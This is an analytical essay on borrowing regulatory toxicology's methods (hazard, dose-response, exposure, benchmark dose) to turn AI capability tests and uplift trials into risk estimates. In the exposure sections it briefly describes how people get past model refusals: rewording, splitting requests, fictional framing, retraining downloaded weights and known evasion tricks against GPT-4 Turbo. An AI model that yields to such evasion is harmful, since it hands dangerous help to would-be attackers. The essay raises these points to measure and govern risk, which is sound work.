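# Using the methods of regulatory toxicology to turn AI capability measurements into risk estimates

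## How toxicologists estimate risk, and what AI capability tests leave out

Government agencies use regulatory toxicology to decide how much of a chemical people may eat, drink or breathe. They rarely have good data on people. They mostly have experiments in which researchers gave rats or mice large doses, and from these they must estimate what much smaller doses will do to a human population. To do this, toxicologists use curves that relate dose to effect, numerical safety factors, estimates of who comes into contact with the chemical, and written default assumptions where evidence is lacking.

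Developers of artificial intelligence have a similar problem. They test their systems for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These tests produce scores, whereas lawmakers describe risk in terms of casualties and financial damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people or by more than a billion dollars in damage. No accepted method converts a test score into an estimate of such harm, and whether the steps toxicologists use could provide one is an open question.

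### The Red Book's four steps

In the 1970s, US agencies fought long public disputes over saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde and other substances, often with little evidence. Congress called for a study of how the agencies assessed such risks, which led to the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), better known as the Red Book. The committee was asked to consider institutional arrangements, such as whether one central body should do all the assessments, and it recommended no major reorganization. It also divided risk assessment into four steps, and the National Academies' *Building Confidence in New Evidence Streams for Human Health Risk Assessment* (2023) still lists the same four.

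In *hazard identification*, assessors determine whether exposure to an agent can cause more cases of some health condition. Studies of exposed people provide the most convincing evidence, but they are scarce because the risk is often low and the disease may take decades to appear. Assessors therefore rely mainly on animal experiments, supported by quick laboratory tests and comparisons of molecular structure. In practice, they often establish whether an agent causes cancer in test animals rather than in people. This substitution depends on toxicologists' assumption, which the National Academies state explicitly, that harm in laboratory mammals adequately predicts harm in humans unless there is evidence to the contrary.

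In *dose-response assessment*, toxicologists estimate how the frequency of the effect changes with the dose. They usually have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones and from animals to people. In the tests that the National Research Council described in 1983, researchers gave one group of animals the highest dose it could tolerate, a second group half that dose, and a control group none. They designed these tests to find out whether a chemical was harmful at all, so a curve that extended down to the doses people meet in daily life could rest on only one or two measured points.

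*Exposure assessment* establishes who comes into contact with the agent, how much of it they receive, how often and for how long. Assessors can also do this for a chemical that nobody has released yet, by estimating the exposures that a release would cause.

*Risk characterization* combines the exposure estimate with the dose-response curve to give the expected number of cases, and includes the uncertainties from all the earlier steps.

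An agency may stop after hazard identification, either because it found no effect or because a statute requires it to act on the hazard alone. At every step, the data leave some inferences unsettled. The committee wanted agencies to choose these inferences in advance and write them down, as part of assessing risk and separately from deciding what to do about it. This practice is much of what makes toxicology look like a method rather than a series of educated guesses.

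### Why a hazard is not yet a risk

A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. A risk is the probability and size of harm in a stated population over a stated time. Suppose assessors have used animal tests to classify a solvent as a likely human carcinogen and have given it a cancer slope factor of 0.02. This means each milligram per kilogram of body weight per day, taken over a lifetime, adds at most about 0.02 to a person's probability of developing cancer.

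- In a town of 100,000 people, each litre of tap water contains 0.035 milligrams of the solvent. An adult of 70 kilograms who drinks two litres a day takes in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram. The added lifetime risk is 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 in 100,000, so the town should expect up to 2 extra cancers.
- In a village of 500 people, the water contains fifty times as much. Each villager's added risk is 1 in 1,000, far worse than in the town, yet the expected number of extra cancers is only 0.5.
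- In a warehouse, the solvent sits in sealed drums that never leak. The expected number is zero.

The solvent is equally hazardous in all three places. Nothing in the animal test separates them, and an official who had read only the test report could not say whether to expect no cancers or a hundred. (The sums also assume that added risk stays proportional to dose all the way down, which is itself a matter of long dispute.)

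For harms other than cancer, agencies usually calculate a daily dose that they expect to be safe, rather than a number of cases. LibreTexts' *Dose-Response Assessment*, a chapter of an online chemistry textbook, gives an example in which the lowest dose with an observed effect in animals was 50 milligrams per kilogram per day. Assessors divide this by 10 four times, to allow for differences among people, the step from animals to humans, the shortness of the study and the lack of a dose without effect, which gives 0.005 milligrams per kilogram per day. An agency can use this figure to set a limit, but not to estimate how many people would fall ill at twice that limit, so even toxicology often does not produce a full risk estimate.

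### What developers measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a system's score is typically the share it completes correctly. A capability test may be a benchmark or something more elaborate, such as a simulated company network that the system tries to break into. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, discusses the worry that an AI model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Testers might examine the model alone, by measuring how accurately it answers biology questions, or examine its effect on a person, by measuring whether access to the model shortens the time that person needs to draw up a plan for misuse.

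A score also depends on the test conditions as much as on the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have, and that small changes in prompt wording can shift results considerably. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers did not bring it out.

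Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system, compared with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers need a comparison group. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend three arms: people working with ordinary resources such as web search, the AI system working alone, and people working with the AI system. Their main measure is a ratio,

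U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it).

If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task unaided and 30% complete it with the system's help, U is 3. If nobody succeeds unaided, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the system has made something newly possible, and therefore as grounds for the closest scrutiny. U has no units, so one can compare studies of different tasks. However, it does not show the absolute difference in success rates, which matters at least as much for estimating harm. A rise from 1% to 3% also gives a U of 3, but it adds 2 successes per hundred attempts, while the rise from 10% to 30% adds 20.

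Uplift is closer to harm than an AI benchmark score, but researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon. They therefore use harmless stand-in tasks, and have to argue that success on these predicts success on the real task.

Developers compare such measurements with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, surveys twelve published policies and finds capability thresholds in nine. The procedure is much the same in each. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, then check whether a model has any of them.

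Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two capability levels. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimize the associated risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. For biology, the framework defines High in terms of uplift, as giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond a baseline of the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's first policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, likewise tied capability levels to required protections, and the company promised to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time. Anthropic substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, has a chapter on risk reports and their external review.

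A capability threshold is more like the textbook's 0.005 milligrams than the town's two cancers, because it marks a point for action without stating the expected harm. But a toxicologist can show how the 0.005 was calculated. Anterola and colleagues describe the companies' thresholds as ad hoc, with limited justification, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

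### A higher score, and how many more attacks?

Cyberattacks are a useful example because the data on them are better than for most severe harms. Anterola and colleagues measure capability with a published test that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Suppose that last year's best model completed 16 steps and a new one completes 24. The new model is clearly more capable, but a government would still need to estimate how much more harm to expect.

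Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm from one type of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage from each success. The harm due to AI is this product with AI in the world minus the same product without it. Now put in some invented numbers. Before the new model, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year on small firms, 2% succeed, and each success costs a million dollars, for a total of 20 million. After its release, several things could happen.

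| What happens after release (invented figures) | Attempts | Success rate | Annual harm | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards keep criminals from using the model | 1,000 | 2% | $20 million | none |
| Criminals use it to attack more skilfully | 1,000 | 3% | $30 million | +$10 million |
| Cheaper attacks also draw in more criminals | 3,000 | 3% | $90 million | +$70 million |
| Defenders use it first, to repair their systems | 1,000 | 1% | $10 million | −$10 million |

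The test result is 24 out of 32 steps in every row. It relates only loosely to P, because the simulated network is not a real company with staff who might notice an intruder. It provides no information about N or h.

Using real figures does not yet make the calculation reliable. Anterola and colleagues call the simulated network the best available public proxy, but warn that it does not directly estimate the success of real cybercrime. They present their own attack volumes and success probabilities as illustrative priors. The damage that would occur without AI is also uncertain. The estimate they adopt for global cybercrime damage is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Because that interval is so wide, AI could add substantially to the damage without a detectable change in the totals.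 They tried the same structure for biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number.

Toxicologists and AI testers both extrapolate from their results, but toxicologists often start from a test that records actual harm. A tumour in a laboratory rat is such a harm, although it occurs in a different species and at a different dose from those of interest. When a model completes 24 steps of a simulated attack, the test measures an ability, and no harm has yet occurred. Any harm would depend on later steps, including whether people choose to use that ability.

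### Matching the steps

The pairing below is a construction for illustration, not a published scheme.

| Step in toxicology | Possible AI counterpart | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification: can the chemical cause this harm? | Capability tests and uplift trials: can the system help someone cause this harm? | Evidence that success on test tasks carries over to the real ones |
| Dose-response assessment: how does the effect change with dose? | A curve from capability, or from the amount of AI help received, to the probability of a successful attack | An agreed unit of dose, and observed outcomes to fit the curve to |
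| Exposure assessment: who receives how much, and for how long? | An estimate of how many would-be attackers can reach the system, in what form and past which safeguards | Counts of such people, and tested figures for how well safeguards hold |
| Risk characterization: how many cases, and how uncertain? | Added attacks, deaths or losses per year, with a range | A reliable baseline without AI, and numbers from the three rows above |

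Several writers have published parts of this approach. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) works out the size of a risk from hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. Its example is software that courts use to assess reoffending, and it addresses legal rights rather than mass casualties. *Safe(r) Self-Driving Labs*, a forum post on automated laboratories, multiplies hazard by exposure by probability, and defines exposure as how easily someone could get the necessary materials and equipment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) instead adapts methods that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft.

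To account for exposure, Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how people can access the model. The factor is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's public interface, less than 1 when the developer restricts access, and possibly more than 1 when people can download the model and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues again use their own priors for these factors.

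Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression that would predict human uplift from a model's scores on several AI benchmarks, so that researchers need not repeat a slow human trial for every new release. They give the form of the equation but have not estimated its coefficients. Even a fitted version would predict only uplift, and researchers would still need to estimate the number of attackers and the damage per attack. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI have gone further and estimated harm, using expert judgement where data are lacking. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* explicitly compares AI with toxic substances, focusing on history and policy.

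As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a complete toxicology-style method for AI. There is no accepted unit for a dose of AI assistance and no dose-response curve fitted to observed severe harm. Nobody has established a safety factor for AI based on measurements, or a no-effect level, which in toxicology is the highest tested dose at which a study found no statistically significant adverse effect.

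## What would count as a dose of AI, and who is exposed

Before anyone can draw a dose-response curve for AI, they have to decide what goes on the horizontal axis. Toxicologists put a dose there, and they have a standard way of calculating it. EPA's *Exposure Assessment Tools by Routes*, an online guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives this formula for a chemical that people swallow:

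average daily dose = (C × IR × EF × ED) ÷ (BW × AT).

C is the concentration in the water or food, IR the amount a person takes in each day, EF the days of exposure per year, ED the years of exposure, BW body weight, and AT the averaging time in days. The dose is in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

The town in the previous section had 0.035 milligrams of solvent in each litre of water, and the calculation there assumed that people drank it every day of their lives. EPA's *Recommended Default Exposure Factors* (2014) instead assume an 80-kilogram adult who drinks 2.5 litres a day, 350 days a year, for 26 years of a 70-year life. This gives

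(0.035 × 2.5 × 350 × 26) ÷ (80 × 70 × 365) ≈ 0.00039,

and a resident's added cancer risk falls from 2 in 100,000 to about 0.8 in 100,000. For harms other than cancer, assessors average over the 26 years of exposure rather than the whole lifetime, and the same water then gives a dose of about 0.00105. Some effects depend on the peak rather than any average, as *Calculating Exposure Doses*, a US guide for health assessors, points out. So even for a chemical, the dose depends partly on which harm the assessor has in mind.

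Still, a milligram is the same amount in every laboratory, zero milligrams means that none of the chemical is present, and 2 milligrams is twice as much as 1. Measurement theorists call this a ratio scale. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, differences have a meaning but ratios do not, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, 2025). The arithmetic of the previous section needs a ratio scale, because multiplying a dose by a slope factor, or dividing it by 10 for safety, makes no sense if the zero point is arbitrary. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that quantitative risk analysis requires variables of a known scale type, and complains that AI evaluation rarely engages with measurement theory.

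Toxicologists also distinguish the potential dose, the amount of a chemical that enters the mouth, from the internal dose, the amount that reaches the blood. The internal dose can be much smaller if the gut absorbs the chemical poorly. Similarly, people may take in only part of the advice they receive.

### Capability, use or uplift

A model's capability, which developers already measure, resembles a chemical's potency more than its dose, because it stays the same however many people use the model. *Potency* is the effect of each unit of dose, which the slope factor of 0.02 describes for the solvent. If capability is potency, the natural dose is the amount of use, measured in hours, messages or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). All of these have units and a true zero.

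There is some evidence for this pairing, which nobody seems to have worked out as a method and which serves here as an illustration. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite tests in which the performance of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks rose log-linearly with the number of tokens they used, over several orders of magnitude. That is, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount to performance. With the model held fixed, then, more use produced more effect, as a dose should. (These agents worked alone, however, so the result does not show how much a person gains from more hours with a model.)

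Doses are hard to compare across AI models. If chemical A is ten times as potent as chemical B, then 10 milligrams of B have the same effect as 1 milligram of A. There is no reason to expect such a fixed ratio between AI models. A strong model might find a working attack in an hour that a weak one would not find in a thousand. Pharmacologists would call this a difference in *efficacy*, the greatest effect a drug can produce at any dose. Capability looks like a mixture of potency and efficacy, so a single number for it would not show which had changed.

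Units of AI use, unlike milligrams of a chemical, are not interchangeable. Someone may spend a hundred hours asking for help with homework and one minute asking for the correction that makes a dangerous plan work. Nearly all the tokens counted would come from the homework, and averaging over time would make this worse by spreading that minute over months. Risk assessors also divide a chemical dose by body weight to compare people of different sizes. An expert and a novice get different amounts of help from the same answer, but nobody has shown what to divide by to adjust for this.

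Uplift avoids several of these problems. It is something like an internal dose, because it counts only the help that took effect. It already takes account of the user's skill and of how well they used the model. Expressed as a difference in success rates, it has a true zero, where the AI adds nothing. (The ratio U equals 1 at that point.)

The objection to using uplift as the dose is that uplift is itself an effect. An experimenter can give a volunteer exactly 10 milligrams of solvent, but can only provide access to a model and measure the uplift that results. This may be tolerable, because toxicologists also treat a concentration in the blood as the result of one process and the cause of the next. A worse problem is that uplift depends on what the model is compared with. If free tools improve next year, the uplift from an unchanged model falls, whereas the size of a solvent dose doesn't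 depend on which other solvents are available.

For deliberate misuse, uplift still seems the best of the three candidates for the dose, because only it describes what a would-be attacker gains. Capability can help predict uplift, and amount of use is a reasonable dose within a single task and model. Amount of use is a stronger candidate where the harm falls on the users themselves, and researchers have begun to test it.

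### Why a percentage makes a poor scale

Capability needs a scale whether it serves as a dose or as a potency. Most AI benchmarks report a percentage, and there is no reason to assume that equal gains in percentage points are equal steps in ability, let alone in danger. If one model improves from 50% to 59% and another from 90% to 99%, both gain nine points, but the first eliminates 18% of its errors and the second eliminates 90%.

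Percentages also saturate: once the best models answer everything correctly, the score stops rising even as the models keep improving. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) systematically studied this problem in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated if the three most capable reference models all answer it correctly, and estimates ability from only the remaining questions, which helps until every question is saturated.

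Faulty tasks add further error. Kirgis and colleagues read the records of AI agents on a simulated airline help desk and found that mistakes and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the test to understate performance by nearly 50%.

Item-response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, does better than a raw percentage. It gives each model an ability *a* and each task a difficulty *d*, and in its simplest form it assumes that

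probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d)).

Researchers estimate all the abilities and difficulties together from a large table of successes and failures. If the tasks are equally hard, an increase in success rate from 50% to 59% is a gain of 0.36 units on this scale, and an increase from 90% to 99% is a gain of 2.40, more than six times as large. The method can also place models that took different tests on one scale if the tests overlap enough.

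The scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so researchers choose where to put the zero. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a test of computer science research, assigns 0 to the model Kimi K2.7, even though that model clearly has some ability. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used scale from the research group Epoch AI, puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those scores make GPT-5 15% more capable, but subtracting 100 from every score would fit the data equally well and make it 67% more capable. It is also unclear whether the scale's steps are equal. *General Scales* reports a dispute in which some researchers defend statements about odds as meaningful, while others reply that any stretching of the scale that keeps the AI models in the same order gives an equally valid model of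 the data.

Human time looks more promising as a measure, because minutes have a true zero. METR timed professional engineers on software tasks and defined an AI system's *time horizon* as the length of task, in human time, that the system completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption, and found that the line is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Minutes are a ratio scale for human labour but not for AI ability. METR's software tasks also differ considerably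 from the tasks of a person planning an attack.

An assessor can still fit a curve over an interval scale. Toxicologists do much the same when they plot effects against the logarithm of dose, whose zero depends on the choice of unit, but they can always convert back to milligrams, which have a true zero. An interval scale has none, so the assessor cannot say that risk is proportional to dose or extend a line down to the point where there is no AI. Dividing by a safety factor has no fixed meaning either, because a tenth of GPT-5's score is 15 on one numbering and 5 on the other.

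### Who is exposed

Exposure to a chemical usually means that the person who receives it is the person who may fall ill. When someone misuses AI, the user receives the help and other people suffer the harm. An assessor therefore has to count would-be attackers first. The obvious calculation, again a construction for illustration, is

requests answered = users × share with harmful aims × requests per person × (1 − refusal rate).

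A model's refusal rate does not determine how many people get dangerous answers from it. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom one in a million wants to do serious harm. Each of these 100 people makes 50 dangerous requests, and the model refuses 95% of such requests in testing. At that rate, it would answer 250 of the 5,000 requests. If each request has an independent 5% chance of success, a person has about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of failing all 50 times, so about 92 of the 100 get at least one answer. If instead each person either always succeeds or always fails, only 5 get any answers. Real attackers probably fall between these extremes, and they also learn from refusals. They can reword a request, break it into harmless-looking parts, present it as fiction or try another company's model. A refusal rate measured on a fixed list of plain requests does not account for this persistence.

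Much of what the formula requires is unavailable when people can download a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A person who has the weights can run the model on a private computer, where the developer cannot see requests or cut off access. The number of downloads is a poor measure of the number of users, since anyone can copy the files. A refusal rate still describes the model as released, and it is sometimes favourable. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reproduces test results from 2024 in which the smaller downloadable Llama 3 model refused 71% of harmful requests and GPT-4o, which people could use only through OpenAI, refused 53%. But users can retrain a downloaded model until it no longer refuses, so the last term of the formula may be close to 1 for a determined attacker. This is why Anterola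 and colleagues allow their access factor to exceed 1 for such models.

### From a refusal rate to a frequency

Yu and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to add exposure to AI safety tests. They reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on simple pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish more severe harms from less severe ones, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for where they draw the lines. A failure rate from such a test, they argue, is not yet the probability of anything in the world. To bring it closer, they propose

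calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

where prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. They took refusal rates from a published AI benchmark and prevalence from WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries to chatbots. These are the figures for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, with the last column recalculated from the formula.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful requests answered per 100,000 queries |
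|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The refusal rates for sexual content and for violence are close, yet the model would answer almost ten times as many requests of the sexual kind, simply because people make more of them. (A shorter table in the paper attaches these two categories' refusal rates and results to the wrong rows. It gives violence a refusal rate of 0.806 and a frequency of 0.0115, but 0.194 × 0.0079 is only about 0.0015. The paper's detailed chart has the pairs the right way round, and they fit the formula.)

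Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and that frequency doesn't measure severity. Catastrophic misuse is also too rare to measure this way. Suppose a log of about a million queries contained no real attempt to plan a mass killing. Statistically, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. On a service that receives 100 million queries a day, that would mean anywhere from 0 to 300 attempts daily.

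To estimate harm from frequency, Yu and colleagues use a copyright example in which a user tricks GPT-4 Turbo into reproducing protected text and the platform has to pay. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries.

| Stage | Estimate | Running result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 a day | 3.65 million queries |
| Queries that use a known trick for evading safeguards | about 1% | 36,500 |
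| The model fails | 0.6% | 219 failures |
| The failure leads to a lawsuit or payment | 0.2% | 0.44 cases |
| Loss per case | $31,591 | about $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten and report a liability of about $10,000 a year. They call it an illustration of the structure rather than a prediction, which is fair because the inputs are rough. The 1% covers tricks of every kind, because the researchers had no figure for the share that concern copyright. The 0.2% is the number of copyright suits filed in US federal courts each year divided by a rough count of takedown notices.

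Yu and colleagues calculate the loss per case, $31,591, by averaging the logarithms of past awards and converting the result back into dollars. This gives a figure close to a typical award, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull far higher. Yu and colleagues do not discuss this problem. If the awards follow a lognormal curve with the spread they report, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the annual liability about $180,000. The choice of average would matter even more for severe harms, where a few events may account for most of the damage.

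The latest version of the paper applies the method to chatbots' replies to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, 12.5% of replies from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and 12.5% from Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 fell below the standard for a good answer. Yet Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential burden of harm from the OpenAI model is about 14 times that from the Anthropic model. The difference comes from their estimates of platform share, 59% against 3%, and it shows that exposure can far outweigh a test score. It is safer to compare only these two models, because the entry for a third, from Google, does not fit the 10% share printed beside it. Yu and colleagues assumed how often teenagers have such conversations, and they say that the burden is not a count of teenagers harmed.

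### When users themselves may be harmed

In that last example, the person who uses the AI is also the person at risk. The toxicological scheme fits such cases best, because researchers can randomize what people receive and measure what happens to them.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a 2025 study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a text or voice version and a type of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. These results don't establish a dose-response curve, because participants chose how long to talk, with individual averages from about 1 to 28 minutes a day, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chosen to talk longer.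 The study also had no group without a chatbot.

The topics were assigned at random, and they affected the results. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed a 28-day study with OpenAI of the same size and design. Only personal daily conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans. The dose therefore evidently depends on the topic as well as the time spent, so five minutes about one's own life can't be counted as the same dose as five minutes about history.

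In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead removed the exposure, randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day and using software to block access. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, a small effect that was still present two weeks after the break ended. Self-reported daily time made no detectable difference to the benefit, though the heaviest users should have gained most if minutes per day were the right dose. People who had held their accounts longer did benefit more, which might point to an effect of cumulative exposure, but long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

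Only one of these trials set a numerical dose directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of a Llama model to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, on a scale from −1 to +1. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for four weeks of weekday conversations, and gave another 1,506 people a single session for comparison. Zero is the model's ordinary behaviour, so a dose can be negative, unlike a dose of a chemical. Attachment to the AI peaked at moderately relationship-seeking settings and then declined, so a straight line through the lowest and highest settings would have missed the peak.

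## Fitting the curve and choosing a starting point

Once toxicologists have chosen a measure of dose and counted how many animals fell ill at each level, they pick a point of departure, the dose from which they extrapolate to lower doses or to humans. The traditional choice is the no-effect level, the highest dose at which animals show no statistically significant adverse effect compared with untreated controls. A difference usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

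Researchers can easily miss a real effect. Suppose they give a chemical to 50 rats and none falls ill. If the true rate of illness at that dose were 6%, they would still have a 4.5% chance (0.94^50) of seeing no cases. So the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 6% (the exact 95% upper bound is 5.8%). With 10 rats and no cases, the upper bound is 26%.

### Why small studies give lenient limits

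Take an invented chemical that harms animals according to the formula

extra risk = 1 − e^(−b × d²),

where d is the dose in milligrams per kilogram per day and b is 0.0001. Untreated animals never show the effect, so the extra risk is simply the share of animals that fall ill: about 1% at a dose of 10, 8.6% at 30 and 63% at 100. Three laboratories test these three doses alongside a control group. They differ only in the number of animals, and all use the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

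| Animals in each group | Average number ill at dose 30 | Number ill needed for significance | Chance of detecting the effect at 30 | Most likely no-effect level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 4 | under 1% | 30 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 5 | 43% | 30 |
| 200 | 17.2 | 5 | over 99% | 10 |

The laboratory with 10 animals per group will almost certainly miss the effect at a dose of 30, where about one animal in twelve falls ill. Its no-effect level will then be three times that of the laboratory with 200 per group. A manufacturer that wants a lenient limit therefore has an incentive to fund a small study.

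Members of the UK Committee on Toxicity (COT), which advises on chemicals in food and consumer products, point out in *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) that assessors don't assume the no-effect level is free of effects. Assessors have long allowed for its limits, partly by dividing it by safety factors.

### The benchmark dose

The main alternative is to fit one curve to all the groups instead of testing each separately. Assessors choose a small effect in advance, often 10% extra risk, and find the dose at which the curve reaches it. This is called the benchmark dose, a term unrelated to AI benchmarks. Extra risk is the share of animals that fall ill because of the dose, out of those that would have stayed well without it. If 20% of controls and 28% of dosed animals have tumours, the extra risk is 8 ÷ 80, or 10%.

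For the invented chemical, the benchmark dose is the solution of

1 − e^(−0.0001 × d²) = 0.1,

which is about 32. Real assessors would have only the noisy counts, so their estimate of 32 would come with a confidence interval, and they would use its lower end as the point of departure. Let that lower bound be 20. A laboratory with fewer animals would get a wider interval and so, as a rule, a lower bound and a stricter limit. This reverses the incentive, because a manufacturer who wants a higher limit now has a reason to pay for a better study.

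But the result depends on the shape of the curve. The formula 1 − e^(−0.01 × d) also gives 63% at a dose of 100, but its benchmark dose is 10.5 rather than 32. Assessors can use the group at 30 to tell the two curves apart, since the earlier curve predicts about 4 sick animals out of 50 there and this one predicts 13. Without that group, they would have to choose a shape on other grounds, and they often don't understand the biology well enough to do so.

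Regulators disagree about whether to rely on a single curve. Since 2017, the European Food Safety Authority has preferred *model averaging*, which means fitting several curves and taking a weighted average of them. In 2022 it switched the whole procedure to Bayesian statistics, which also lets assessors include prior knowledge. The US Environmental Protection Agency has generally preferred to select a single well-fitting curve because the result is easier to interpret, although its software now offers averaging too. According to COT, different software packages can still produce different benchmark doses from the same data.

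COT recommends using the benchmark dose alongside the no-effect level, not as a replacement for it. The benchmark dose is especially useful when even the lowest tested dose had an effect, because the study then cannot provide a no-effect level. When only the highest dose had an effect, there may be too little information to fit a curve, and the no-effect level may be the only option. Some members also worried that assessors who keep only the datasets that suit curve-fitting may discard more informative ones. For future studies, the committee wants more dose levels and clearer outcomes, rather than many animals in a few groups.

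### A trial that found no significant uplift

In trials of AI assistance, a finding of "no significant uplift" corresponds to a no-effect level, though this comparison is again an illustration. These trials usually test a single dose, which is access to AI, against a control group that has only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together stand in for the work of producing a virus. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous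 requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the control group's rate is held at 6.6%, this interval corresponds to success rates with AI from 1.6% to 17%. The models may have greatly reduced novices' chance of success, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

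*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, summarises the lesson as "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means more than about 2.6 times. The trial was too small to show whether there was a smaller effect, because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the control group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed such an effect, as would the laboratory with 50 rats.

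Toxicologists fit a curve to use all their data, and Hong and colleagues did something similar by pooling all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated a 1.42-fold improvement with AI on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, against 55% of the control group. These results suggest a modest benefit that the main comparison could not detect. However, the researchers chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

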